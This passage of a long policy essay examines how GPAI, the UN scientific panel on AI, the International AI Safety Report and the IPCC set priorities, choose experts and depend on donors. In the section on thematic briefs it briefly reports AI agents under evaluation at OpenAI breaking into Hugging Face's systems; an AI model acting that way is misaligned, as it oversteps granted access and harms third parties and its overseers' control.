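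CEIMIA describes its own record in similar terms. Its activity report groups its work under "high-impact projects", and its themes include new models of collaboration and funding and the inclusion of poorer countries. Wyckoff would accept at least part of the point about inclusion, since he calls GPAI's growth from 15 to 29 members its most demonstrable success and credits Canada and France with it.

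The 2022 report has a column for the "impact" of every project, but defines impact as what the project delivered and how it related to GPAI's priorities and the UN's development goals. A finished report therefore counts as impact even if no government has read it. The projects with reported use outside GPAI tend to be those that already had an outside partner, such as the four countries that tested the portal.

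The experts knew by 2022 that this was a weakness. Their main recommendation that year was that governments should "adopt" projects, either by joining the groups that steered them or by paying to expand them. At the Montreal workshop a year later, 80 people from 18 countries came up with 44 ideas. Five of those ideas reached the 2024 plan, but no government had adopted any of the five yet.

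## The Global Partnership on AI inside the OECD since 2024

GPAI merged with the OECD's work on AI after its members failed to agree on new terms for hosting the secretariat. The agreement between Canada, France and the OECD was due to end in December 2023, and a year of talks produced no replacement. Members extended the old arrangement to 30 June 2024 while a working group, initially of 18 governments, sought a permanent one. The group proposed two options, which GPAI (2024) sets out in a concept note for ministers. GPAI could keep its structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or merge with the OECD's AI work and keep its name. The Executive Council chose the merger in March.

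The role of the centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo took longer to settle. The Executive Council approved the plan on 4 June on condition that the secretariat clarify what the centres would do, and one member then asked for more detail on equal treatment and control of the budget. Ministers received the final text on 26 June and had two days to comment, with silence counted as approval.

### Decisions and dues

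All members sit in the Plenary, which approves the programme of work, the budget, new members and finished outputs. It decides by consensus, so one determined government can keep a project off the programme. Ministers give general direction when they meet as the Council. A Steering Group prepares proposals but cannot decide anything. The group includes interested governments, the three centres, the co-chairs of the expert groups, and representatives of business, trade unions and civil society. Any of them can suggest a project.

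The secretariat gained the most. Under GPAI's 2022 rules, it had no part in the substance of the experts' work. Now its staff draft a report's outline with the relevant experts, take comments from the Steering Group and the Plenary, and then write the full text. The hypothetical flood study described earlier could now go ahead without three volunteers to lead it, because an official could write it, but someone would have to pay for that official's time.

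Most of the money comes from the core budget of the OECD's AI programme, to which all OECD countries contribute. The concept note proposed that members outside that budget pay EUR 20,000 a year, compared with an earlier contribution of EUR 54,000 towards GPAI's secretariat. New members still pay EUR 20,000, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, which lists 46 member countries and the European Union. Eight of those countries are outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. If each pays the full fee, they bring in EUR 160,000 a year, enough to employ perhaps one or two officials.

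These eight countries have an equal say over GPAI's programme, which is a gain because the OECD would otherwise only consult them. They have less say over the money. The partnership approves its own budget, but that budget becomes part of the OECD's overall budget, which only OECD members vote on through the governing council. India, for example, could help put a project on the programme but would have no vote on the overall budget that funds it.

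Governments may also add voluntary contributions for a specific project or for the annual ministerial meeting, whose host bears the cost.

### Programme projects and associated projects

A project can reach the public with or without the Plenary's approval. Members created this distinction to separate their own programme from work the experts and centres start themselves.

| | Programme project | Associated project |
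|---|---|---|
| Who agrees to it | All members, by consensus | The experts or a centre, after members have had three weeks to comment |
| Who does the work | Mainly the secretariat, with advice from experts | Experts and the centres' staff |
| Who can pay | The partnership's budget and voluntary contributors | Host countries and outside supporters, in cash or in kind, but not the partnership's budget |
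| Branding | GPAI and OECD logos | A separate, affiliated brand |

A donor cannot add a topic to the programme alone, but it can affect which approved topics the OECD works on. In an April 2024 paper for its governing council, the OECD listed several dozen planned actions on digital policy, from semiconductors to online safety, and warned that some of the proposed work would require additional resources (OECD, 2024). A government that funds one item from such a list stays within the mandate. Items that nobody funds may have to wait, while every project that goes ahead will still match a stated priority.

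Host countries have more influence than other members over associated projects. Canada, France and Japan fund the centres directly, while the other members can comment on proposals but not vote on them. The 2022 rules were stricter and let any member stop a centre from accepting significant outside support for a project. In return for their weaker role, the other governments do not have to endorse the results. A volunteer needs only a centre willing to take on their idea, and a centre that wants the full GPAI brand for a project can still bring it to the Plenary.

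The note also lets other countries do what the three hosts do. Each member may designate a national AI institute, funded by its own government, to run or expand projects in its region. If many do, associated projects will depend less on three governments, but they may also move further from what the members jointly agreed.

### The experts

The merger combined GPAI's experts with the OECD's own volunteer network, ONE AI, into a single expert community, which then had ten working groups. Member governments nominate experts, and the secretariat can invite others to balance disciplines, regions, sectors and gender. Some of the volunteers are civil servants in charge of their country's AI strategy, so the same ministry may supply both the expert who advises on a report and the delegate who approves it.

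The concept note set no time limit on an expert's membership, but the terms that OECD (2024) issued for ONE AI that July limited it to one year at a time. Each OECD country could nominate up to two members per group. Staff noted who attended each meeting, and at the end of the year the secretariat and the co-chairs renewed those who had contributed. They could also drop an expert whose field no longer fitted the group's objectives. The OECD paid no fees and, except in unusual cases, no travel costs.

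If the merged community works as ONE AI did, the programme of work now has more influence on who volunteers than it had at GPAI. GPAI's groups elected their own co-chairs, while ONE AI's secretariat selected them after consulting governments and experts. An expert can still suggest topics and speakers, but has less chance of turning a personal project into the group's work than at GPAI, where Inma Martinez did so with farming in 2021.

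The number of active people is harder to establish. The OECD puts the expert community at over 500, while *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community* gives more than 240. The two pages may date from different months or count different people, and neither number shows who did any work in a given year. Attendance records would show that, and publishing the totals for each group would not identify anyone.

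ONE AI asked experts for a minimum of about 2.5 hours a month, while GPAI used to expect six to eight. If 500 experts all gave the minimum, they would work 15,000 hours a year, only slightly more than GPAI could expect from its 150 or so experts. The larger number of experts is therefore a poor measure of the labour available, but it probably gives the secretariat a wider choice of people to consult.

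The OECD also expects governments to keep supplying experts. A country that wants to join must show that it can nominate people who know enough about AI to be useful. For a country with few specialists, this requirement is likely to be a heavier burden than the EUR 20,000 membership fee.

### The programme of work and Japan's money

Ministers meeting in New Delhi in February 2026 named six areas of work (GPAI, 2026). They wanted more tracking of national AI policies, with live data on computing capacity and investment, and wider use of a reporting system for AI developers that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima process. They also wanted continued analysis of new developments such as AI agents, a larger catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, a policy toolkit for countries inside and outside the partnership, and a study of AI in agriculture and other sectors.

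At least three of the six (the policy database, the catalogue and the reporting system) continue work that the OECD was doing or planning before the merger. None of GPAI's old priorities (climate, health, human rights and a "resilient society") is on the list by name, but agriculture is, although it was never one of them. Governments have plenty of other reasons to care about farming, so Martinez's project may not be why it was included.

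A mismatch score would be meaningless here. Ministers stated their priorities largely as projects that the secretariat was already running, so the priorities and the projects match almost by definition.

The share of the OECD's AI work that depends on voluntary contributions does not appear to be public. The best evidence comes from one donor, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. In its *令和4年度行政事業レビューシート* (2022), an annual review of a single budget line, the ministry wrote that important OECD projects run on voluntary contributions from members. It had written much the same in an earlier *行政事業レビューシート*, from around 2010. The ministry has given money to the OECD's committee on digital policy since 2001. It paid 27 million yen in about 2009 and 101 million in 2021, and it plans to give 130 million in fiscal 2026. At 180 yen to the euro, the 2026 amount is about EUR 720,000,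 more than four times what the eight non-OECD members of GPAI would pay in fees. That money covers all of the committee's digital work, not just AI.

Japanese officials say openly that the money is meant to promote Japan's policies in an internationally consistent form and to strengthen the country's voice. They judge the grant partly by how many Japanese officials chair or vice-chair the committee and its working parties, and they calculate its cost per post, which was 20.2 million yen in 2021. They also check the Japanese share of the committee's professional staff, which met its 4% target that year. The aim in *経済協力開発機構（ＯＥＣＤ）への拠出*, a sheet from around 2016 by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, was to promote committee projects that reflect Japanese policy.

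In the 2022 sheet, officials reported success, including that the projects Japan had planned went ahead. They were justifying the spending, so they had an incentive to credit the grant, and the OECD might have done the same projects anyway. The subjects also changed a good deal while the money continued. Around 2010 the ministry mentioned online security, privacy and competition in broadband, but by 2022 it put AI first. Japan seems to have been paying for a regular say in the OECD's work more than for a single topic, although it may have helped bring about each change of subject.

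### Whether the mandate or the money came first

The Hiroshima reporting system is the clearest case of a mandate that came before the work. Japan chaired the G7 in 2023, when the group agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor whether companies apply the code, according to the Italian presidency's summary in *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024). Twenty organisations took part in a pilot. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* lists the organisations in a task force that also informed the design. The system opened in February 2025.

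The mandate for the reporting system came from the seven G7 governments, and the rest of GPAI's members took the project on afterwards. By then, Japan had been funding the OECD committee's work for more than twenty years, so the order of events does not show how much Japan achieved as G7 chair and how much as a donor. The ministry's budgets list the OECD contribution under the same heading as the Hiroshima process and give no amount for the reporting system. Without that figure I can only guess, but Japan's role as G7 chair seems enough to explain what it achieved.

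The reporting system later received support in kind. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* describes a discussion of the system that the OECD, the Japanese ministry, Infosys and Microsoft jointly hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. Microsoft develops the kind of AI that the code covers, so it was helping to promote reporting rules in which it had a stake.

The policy toolkit began with a government that has much less money to offer. Costa Rica said at a June 2025 session that it had initiated the project, according to Digital Watch's summary, *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI*, and ministers included the toolkit in their list the following February. Japan's support appears later, in the 2026 action plan of its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The plan includes a workshop on the toolkit and the Hiroshima system, which the ministry would run with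 the OECD and Thailand's foreign ministry. The idea seems to have come before the outside support, and a small economy got its topic onto the list. However, it is unclear who paid for the drafting, and a larger donor may have made it possible.

Germany's money came at an earlier stage of its project. In 2020 the OECD began a programme on AI in work, innovation, productivity and skills, which it describes as "led and supported by Germany". By the time the OECD included the effect of AI on jobs and skills in its digital priorities in April 2024, the programme was already in its second phase, with staff from three directorates. The earlier funding did not necessarily create the OECD's interest in the subject, since the OECD already had a directorate for employment and had adopted its AI principles in 2019.

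The second phase was due to run until 2025, so the programme is a useful test of what happens when a donor's commitment ends. Ministers did not name jobs among GPAI's main projects in February 2026. That is weak evidence of a decline, because their list was not exhaustive and other parts of the OECD study employment. Counting the OECD's publications on AI and work before and after 2025, and noting who funded each, would provide much better evidence.

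### The centres in 2025 and 2026

Japan planned its centre around a national goal, and set money aside, before the merged partnership existed. In its budget for fiscal 2024, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications proposed a "GPAI Japan Centre" that would advance the Hiroshima process and study generative AI, and so help to shape international rules and develop Japanese industry. The same plan included 200 million yen of new money for international rule-making on AI. *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025* (GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center, 2025) also refers to the G7 leaders' Hiroshima statement of October 2023 in its account of the centre's founding.

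The centres' projects only loosely reflect that purpose. Their work plan for 2026 has nine associated projects, and the centres describe seven of them:

- a mentoring programme for teams that want to put responsible AI into practice, which called for its third group of applicants in 2025
- workshops and tools to help governments share their data
- VIADUCT, which studies how to get data holders to share data for training AI
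- a network of laboratories that study AI at work, which published a report in 2025 and plans joint research
- student projects at all three centres, which began in 2021
- datasets and models for languages and cultures that AI serves poorly
- an open online platform for good practice in using and governing AI

The last two are new and grew out of the Tokyo workshop. The other five continue the subjects of three of GPAI's old working groups: responsible AI, data governance and the future of work. None is mainly about health or climate. None of the seven descriptions mentions the Hiroshima process, although the platform for good practice could well serve it. The established groups and their volunteers seem to have influenced the projects more than the old priorities or Japan's stated aim did, though two projects are missing from the list.

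Most of the money still comes from national governments. The Canadian grant that appears to have funded the Montreal centre was due to end in September 2025, but the centres still report national funding in 2026, so Canada has presumably replaced or extended it. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications plans to support the Tokyo centre in fiscal 2026 from a budget line of 300 million yen. That line also pays for work on data flows and internet governance, so the centre's share must be less than the full amount. The centres invite governments and other organisations to sponsor the expansion of promising projects, but they name no sponsor for any of the seven projects.

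## The United Nations scientific panel on AI and the International AI Safety Report

The idea of an IPCC for AI, which Canada and France had turned into GPAI by 2020, came back at the United Nations in 2024, when an advisory body to the Secretary-General recommended a scientific panel. That September, member states promised one in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They summarise existing research in one report a year, without recommending policies, and may add shorter "thematic briefs" when they think it necessary. The panel does not cover military uses of AI.

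Governments kept very little control over the content, and no group of them has to approve a draft. The Panel's co-chairs can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) records one such meeting on 19 June 2026, less than two weeks before the first report came out. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed a council of member states that could review the annual report and add footnotes, but the resolution did not include one.

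### Forty places and 2,600 applicants

The UN advertised the posts in September and October 2025. Its *Open Call for Candidates* described them as "non-remunerated", but more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, about 65 for each place. According to Guterres, the Secretary-General, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates. He then recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Governments could nominate people, but under the resolution their nominations were entitled only to "due consideration". The resolution also required a balance of regions and genders, and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or from the same employer. The 19 women and 21 men appointed came from 37 countries, with two members each from China, Germany and the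 United States.

Several governments had reservations. An American representative complained of "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the Panel, the Inquirer reported. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that Ukraine abstained because the Russian nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. China was more concerned with the subject matter and wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building (help for countries that lack AI skills and computing power) as a "core issue", according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

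GPAI could not start a project until it had found volunteers to lead it. The Panel had more volunteers than it needed, which gave influence to whoever chose among them. Experts mostly write about what they know, so by choosing the members, the three UN bodies and the Secretary-General had some effect on the Panel's subjects before it first met.

The unpaid members had a heavy workload. They first met on 3 March, spent three days meeting in Madrid in April, and held more than 60 online meetings in about three months, roughly five a week. Presumably nobody attended them all. Universities, companies and institutes were in effect paying for much of this time, and nobody has published an estimate of the cost. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations,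 an American think tank.

### Staff and donors

The resolution asked the Secretary-General to provide staff "within existing resources", so the Panel would get no extra money from members' dues. It encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions and required these to be public. Existing resources were tight. At the report's launch (also covered by UN Transcripts), Guterres said that member states did not always pay their dues in full or on time. Until the day before the launch, the UN also had to return "unspent" money that it had never received.

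In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) thanks four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic group. The secretariat writes that without them the Panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities". It gives no amounts or conditions, and does not separate money from in-kind contributions. Spain's contribution may have included hosting the Madrid meeting, but that is a guess.

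For the UN as a whole, these gifts are earmarked, because the donors gave them to one body. If no donor attached a topic, the Panel could still use them much like core funding. Only the grant agreements would show whether any donor did.

The report names 21 people in the secretariat. Nine work for the digital office, including its head, Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the secretariat. Two of the nine handle fundraising and logistics. Another nine are "rapporteurs" from other UN bodies, including three from UNESCO. The remaining three, from the United Nations University, help with drafting and editing, and answer to the Panel on content. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings.

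One published criticism of the report is that it does not build on existing instruments such as UNESCO's own recommendation on AI ethics. That omission would be odd if the three UNESCO rapporteurs had much influence over the report, so it is a small sign that the agencies did not use their position to promote themselves.

### Seven domains and who chose them

The Panel's mandate covers the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI. Almost any research on civilian AI fits that description, so a mismatch score against the mandate would be zero whatever the Panel wrote about. The table makes a slightly stricter comparison, matching the report's seven domains to the themes that the same resolution set for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the annual UN meeting where the Panel presents its report. The matching is a matter of judgement, and the page counts are approximate and include charts.

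| Domain in the July 2026 report | Pages | Closest theme of the Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | 4 | Technical implications |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | 2 | Social implications |
| Economic implications | 1 | Economic implications |
| Security, systems and environment | 3 | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI |
| Human rights, information and democracy | 3 | Human rights |
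| Culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety | 2 | Cultural, linguistic and ethical implications |
| Management, governance and reliability | 3 | Oversight; compatibility of national approaches; open-source AI |

The remaining theme, gaps in capacity, has no domain of its own, but the Panel gives it a section in the overview that comes before the domains. China therefore got some of what it asked for, although the resolution that every government had accepted already included the theme. The Panel added the environment and child safety.

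If the seven domains had equal weight, the mismatch score for the page counts would be about 0.15, mostly because AI science gets four pages and economics gets only one. But nobody asked for equal weight, and economics may be short because there is little evidence. The Panel lists productivity and jobs among the subjects it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about.

The members probably chose the domains. They write that they "exercised full discretion" over what went into the report, and the resolution lets them set up working groups as they see fit. But the Panel does not appear to have published any account of how it chose the domains or which members worked on each. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object to this in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its*. They argue that unless the Panel explains how it ranked its topics, readers cannot tell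 whether the ranking reflects a considered judgement of importance or merely who was on the Panel. At the launch, co-chair Maria Ressa mentioned one working group, on AI's effects on people, and a "big discussion" about a separate brief on children, but she did not describe the other groups.

The report's references show the volunteers' influence more directly than its headings do. The Panel cites a paper that Panel member Anna Korhonen co-wrote for its claim that over 1,000 languages have the data and social foundations for inclusion in AI but remain unserved. It cites an article by Bernhard Schölkopf, another member, to explain why language models produce fluent but false statements. The box on open-source AI names GigaChat, a model from the Russian bank Sberbank, and cites the developer's own article. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists Sberbank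 among members' employers.

All of this has an innocent explanation. The UN picked leading researchers, whose papers any competent review would cite, and the box also lists models from China, India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. A few entries by members in a reference list of 386 prove little. But 40 people who have to write a report in a month and a half will naturally start from work they already know, and a reader has no way of noticing which studies were left out because nobody on the Panel knew about them.

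The first thematic brief is a better test of how the Panel responds to events. In July the Panel planned briefs on "pressing issues as they arise" and listed several possible subjects, including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. The first brief it released, on 21 September, was *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), which was on none of these. It examined how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that summer. The Panel had said that the July list was incomplete, and an incident of that size would have drawn the attention of any scientific panel. But loss of control over AI is also a central concern of the other co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Both the incident and his interests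 would have favoured this subject, so the brief doesn't show which of them led to the choice. Money is the least likely explanation, because no donor could have planned for the incident.

### Independence from governments

Oweke, who had earlier represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, published his analysis in June 2026, three weeks before the report. He argues that a body like this needs both political legitimacy and scientific credibility. In his view, governments trust an assessment more when it responds to their priorities and reflects conditions in their countries, and policymakers may ignore one that governments had no part in. But too much government involvement harms the science, and scientists lose credibility if governments can suppress inconvenient findings.

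The climate and biodiversity panels handle this by involving governments at fixed stages. Governments help define the questions and approve the summaries, while experts assess the evidence and write the reports. This makes the process slow. A full cycle takes six to seven years for climate and about three for biodiversity, but the AI Panel has to report every year. It has no assembly of governments to write its rules of procedure, and the resolution does not supply them, so the co-chairs and vice-chairs must both write and apply them.

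This was a compromise. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could give the Panel administrative guidance, and more say in nominations. Wealthy countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies at a distance. They also wanted distance from the UN, because its agencies compete for mandates and donors. Member states did not want to hand the secretariat to the UN's digital office and preferred to draw on several agencies. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with ITU and UNESCO taking part.

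Oweke says little about the Panel's donors, but they complicate his account. The developing countries asked for a formal link to the Panel and did not get one. Germany, Japan and Spain, all high-income countries, now have an informal link, because the Panel says it could not have worked without its donors. There is no evidence that any of the three has used this link. But a rule that formally excludes all governments will in practice most disadvantage those that cannot afford to donate.

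The report contains one small test of donor influence. Japan has promoted the G7's Hiroshima process through the OECD for years. The Panel's governance chapter lists more than a dozen summits, standards bodies and networks where AI developers, governments or scientists already talk to each other. The list includes the OECD's partnership with GPAI and two Chinese and Russian conferences but omits the Hiroshima process, so any Japanese money meant to publicize the process did not get it mentioned there.

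### The dispute over conflicts of interest

Candidates for the Panel must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they apply, and members must keep doing so. The resolution requires donors' contributions to be made public, but not members' declarations, and the public could not see those declarations at the launch.

On 25 September 2026, four days after the brief on OpenAI's agents, the British outlet Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026). The investigation reports that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. The headline names the companies as OpenAI and Anthropic and says the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

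The headline and the summary below it make claims about relationships, but neither alleges that a donor changed a finding or the choice of a topic. Neither specifies whether the donors gave to the Panel itself or to its members' other work. The concession is hard to judge from a single quoted word, because admitting that a conflict could arise is much less serious than admitting that one affected a decision. No other outlet appears to have confirmed the investigation independently.

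The Panel's publications show no obvious favouritism towards either company. In July it wrote that assurance about the safety of the most advanced systems "largely depends on developer goodwill", and that too few firms hold too much power. Its September brief concluded that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices in the OpenAI incident, and it questioned how companies train AI agents.

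Influence over what the report emphasizes would be harder to see. Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden think it emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covers the everyday harms of existing systems thinly. They link this to the research agendas of some prominent members, and do not blame the donors. The report's overview only partly supports their view. Of its eight sections, two are mainly about the most advanced systems (one on testing them and one on AI agents), three cover the concentration of AI and the gaps between countries, two cover disinformation and human rights, and one covers what makes AI useful in practice. The presentation to reporters fits their complaint better, since two of the three headlines Ressa gave were the pace of progress and the lack of guaranteed control.

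They add that missing information about donors and interests is "not evidence of capture", but argue that readers should not have to take the Panel's independence on trust. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, the WHO discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC has a standing committee that reviews confidential declarations. The Panel could adopt any of these practices. The critics also have connections, which they and their editors disclose. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network.

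### A report with one sponsor

One government, Britain's, started the International AI Safety Report. It commissioned the report at the AI safety summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and asked Bengio to chair it. The interim edition, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), lists a British government secretariat at the country's AI Safety Institute and one person from Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. It also thanks five organisations based in Britain for comments, including the AI Safety Institute.

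Bengio and the expert writers decide what the report contains, but other governments formally advise on it. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* describes an advisory panel with nominees from the 30 countries invited to the summit, the UN, the OECD and the European Union, although Australia did not yet have a nominee in July 2025. The nominees advise the chair on the content and promote the findings at home. The 30 invited governments have a regular advisory role in a report that one of them sponsors, while the UN's 193 member states have no comparable role in their own Panel's report.

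Britain, the sponsor, wanted a report on the safety of advanced AI, and the writers produced one. Britain did not ask for a general account of what AI is good for, which takes up a good part of the UN report. Here the priority clearly came before the work, but Britain supplied both the priority and the money.

The report's scope later narrowed. The first full edition, in January 2025, covered a wide range of harms from general-purpose AI, including biased outputs, threats to privacy, copyright disputes and environmental costs. The 2026 edition concentrated on emerging risks from the most capable systems, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and no longer had separate chapters on those four subjects. Between the two editions, in February 2025, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom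 of speech.

The timing suggests that the report followed its sponsor, but there is another good explanation. By 2026 the UN was setting up a panel with a much wider remit, and two international reports on the same broad subject would have been wasteful. Either reason would have led to a narrower report, so we can't tell which applied from the shorter list of subjects. Minutes of the discussions between Bengio, the secretariat and the advisory panel would help, because they could show who proposed the change and when. A chair who had always cared most about the severe risks may have needed no persuading.

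### The same chair twice

Bengio has chaired the Safety Report from the start, and the UN Panel's members elected him one of their two co-chairs in March 2026. Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the Safety Report's advisory panel, is also a member of the UN Panel. Mila says that several people from its community contributed to the UN report.

The overlap shows in the text of the UN report, which cites the 2026 Safety Report at least six times and lists it twice under different numbers, probably because of the deadline. The main message of the Panel's chapter on governance is an idea from the Safety Report, the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers must either act on weak evidence or wait until it may be too late. The Panel's overview also reflects Ressa's concerns. She has spent years warning that disinformation destroys a "shared reality", and a section of the overview covers how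 AI can erode it.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, traces the report's definition of AI to wording from the OECD and the EU's AI Act, and argues that the Panel's revision further obscures the people who build AI systems. The Panel writes of machines that "perceive, learn and act". At the launch, however, Bengio told reporters that the technology "is not some God-given thing" and that humans develop it under rules they can change.

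There is a strong practical case for having the same person in both roles. Most of the Panel's members had never worked together, and few knew how the UN operates. Bengio had already led a large group of scientists through a report that dozens of governments were following. He also brought a recent survey of the research, without which six weeks of writing would have produced a much less substantial report. Continuity also makes findings easier to compare from year to year and allows the work to be divided between the two reports. Although the UN had 2,600 applicants for the Panel, people with Bengio's experience were scarce. The 40 members it selected chose him from among themselves.

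However, the two reports confirm each other less than they seem to, because one partly rests on the other and Bengio helped to lead both. A minister who reads the same warning in both may count it as two independent judgements. In resource-dependence terms, Bengio's experience also gives him leverage over both bodies, whether he wants it or not. If he had a conflict of interest, fell ill or changed jobs, it would affect two of the main international assessments of AI at once.

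The Panel might have reached the same conclusions under a different co-chair, since much of the research on AI agents supports them. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, the next annual report will inform the Global Dialogue in May 2027. If the Panel names the members who write each of that report's chapters, outsiders could begin to distinguish Bengio's influence from that of the other 39.

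## The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change: unpaid authors and voluntary money

The IPCC, which Canada and France once hoped to copy for AI, has relied on unpaid authors and voluntary contributions for more than 35 years. It publishes the names of its authors, the amounts its donors give and the comments governments make on its drafts. Researchers can therefore test some claims about the IPCC that are still guesswork for GPAI and the UN's AI panel.

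### How a report gets its topics and its authors

The IPCC has 195 member governments, which make all major decisions in plenary sessions. Its work runs in cycles of roughly five to seven years. In each cycle, three working groups write long reports on the physical science of climate change, on its impacts and how people can adapt, and on cutting emissions. The IPCC also writes shorter special reports, and methodology reports that explain how countries should count their emissions. The seventh cycle began in 2023.

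Governments settle the subjects of the reports before the authors are chosen. They elect a bureau to lead the cycle, which includes a chair, vice-chairs and two co-chairs for each working group, and they decide which reports the panel will produce. In a stage called scoping, experts work out what each report should cover, and the governments then agree on the outline. The bureau chooses the authors after that.

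A methodology report on carbon removal, due in 2027, followed this order. Governments approved its outline in Lima in October 2025, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reflections from the IPCC Plenary in Lima on the Road to COP30*. The report will leave out marine methods, which the research institute Climate Analytics (2025) calls speculative and risky. The authors started work in mid-April 2026, the Pacific news agency PINA reported. An oceanographer who thought the IPCC should cover marine methods could volunteer, but the outline had already excluded them. At GPAI, by contrast, one volunteer's idea was enough to start a project on farming.

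The order of the Panel's decisions also limits governments. *Back to basics for the IPCC*, by Slade, Pathak and colleagues, points out that the Panel elects co-chairs for three working groups before it decides on the reports, so three very long reports follow almost automatically. The writers all worked in technical support units during the sixth cycle. They suggest choosing priority topics before the next elections, because shorter reports on particular subjects may be more useful to policymakers.

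Scientists who want to write a report apply to their national focal point, often the environment ministry or the weather service, or someone else puts their name forward. The focal point sends a selection of candidates to the IPCC. Observer organisations and members of the IPCC's bureau can also nominate people. The bureau makes the final choice, looking for expertise and a balance of regions, gender and previous experience. For the sixth assessment, it chose 721 authors from 2,858 nominations, according to *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026).

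About one nomination in four succeeds, so no government can count on getting a particular person selected. But governments do influence the pool of candidates. Slade and colleagues write that some countries nominate no women, others nominate no early-career researchers, and many nominate nobody.

### The authors of the seventh assessment

The bureau chose the current authors in August 2025. Tandon (2025) counted more than 660 of them, from 90 countries, in *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, written for the climate news site Carbon Brief. Institutions in the global south employ 42% of them, a record for an IPCC assessment. Almost a third of the total come from five countries: the United Kingdom (59), the United States (55), Australia (34), Germany (32) and China (29).

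These counts are based on where authors work. By citizenship, half the authors are from the global south. Of the 59 authors working in the UK, 28 are citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile. IPCC scientists have told Carbon Brief that people from the global south often find it easier to apply through an institution in the north. Saudi Arabia has 13 authors at its institutions, but only five authors are Saudi citizens.

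The United States had 74 authors in the sixth assessment, about 10% of the total, and now has about 8%. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal agency for weather and oceans, went from eight authors to one, and the IPCC's list shows that person's affiliation ending with retirement in April 2025. In February 2025, Donald Trump pulled the United States out of an IPCC meeting in China and ordered federal scientists at NOAA and another research programme to stop their IPCC work.

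The American government could withdraw its own employees, but it did not control most of the country's climate scientists. About 50 American authors and reviewers were still attending meetings in spring 2026, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. Whether the reports will suffer from the loss of NOAA's staff is less clear. Other authors can cite the agency's published research, but they may know less about the weaknesses of its data.

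### What volunteering costs

During the sixth cycle, the IPCC produced three working group reports, three special reports, a methodology report and a synthesis report. Slade and colleagues write that this workload pushed the organisation and its authors "to breaking point". In September 2022 the co-chairs warned that a significant number of authors would not take part again, or would not recommend it to others. Slade and colleagues repeat the warning but give no number. They write from experience and did not survey IPCC authors, so their paper is better evidence of what problems occurred than of how common they were.

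The workload was hardest on women, early-career academics, young parents and authors from the global south. Some universities relieved their authors of other duties, but authors in the global south had particular trouble getting this time off. Some lead authors could pay for a research assistant. Others had unreliable electricity or internet connections, or lived in countries where they could not use shared online documents. The IPCC paid for many of these authors to travel, but sometimes chose routes so long that the authors could not attend the meeting.

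Unequal support can also affect a report's content. Authors in the global south were supposed to get scientific papers through a library run by the UN Environment Programme. They could not search it and had to send requests to librarians, who did not have access to all the papers either, so many relied on colleagues in richer countries for papers. An author who does this is more likely to assess the literature those colleagues already know, even if the chapter has a good balance of nationalities.

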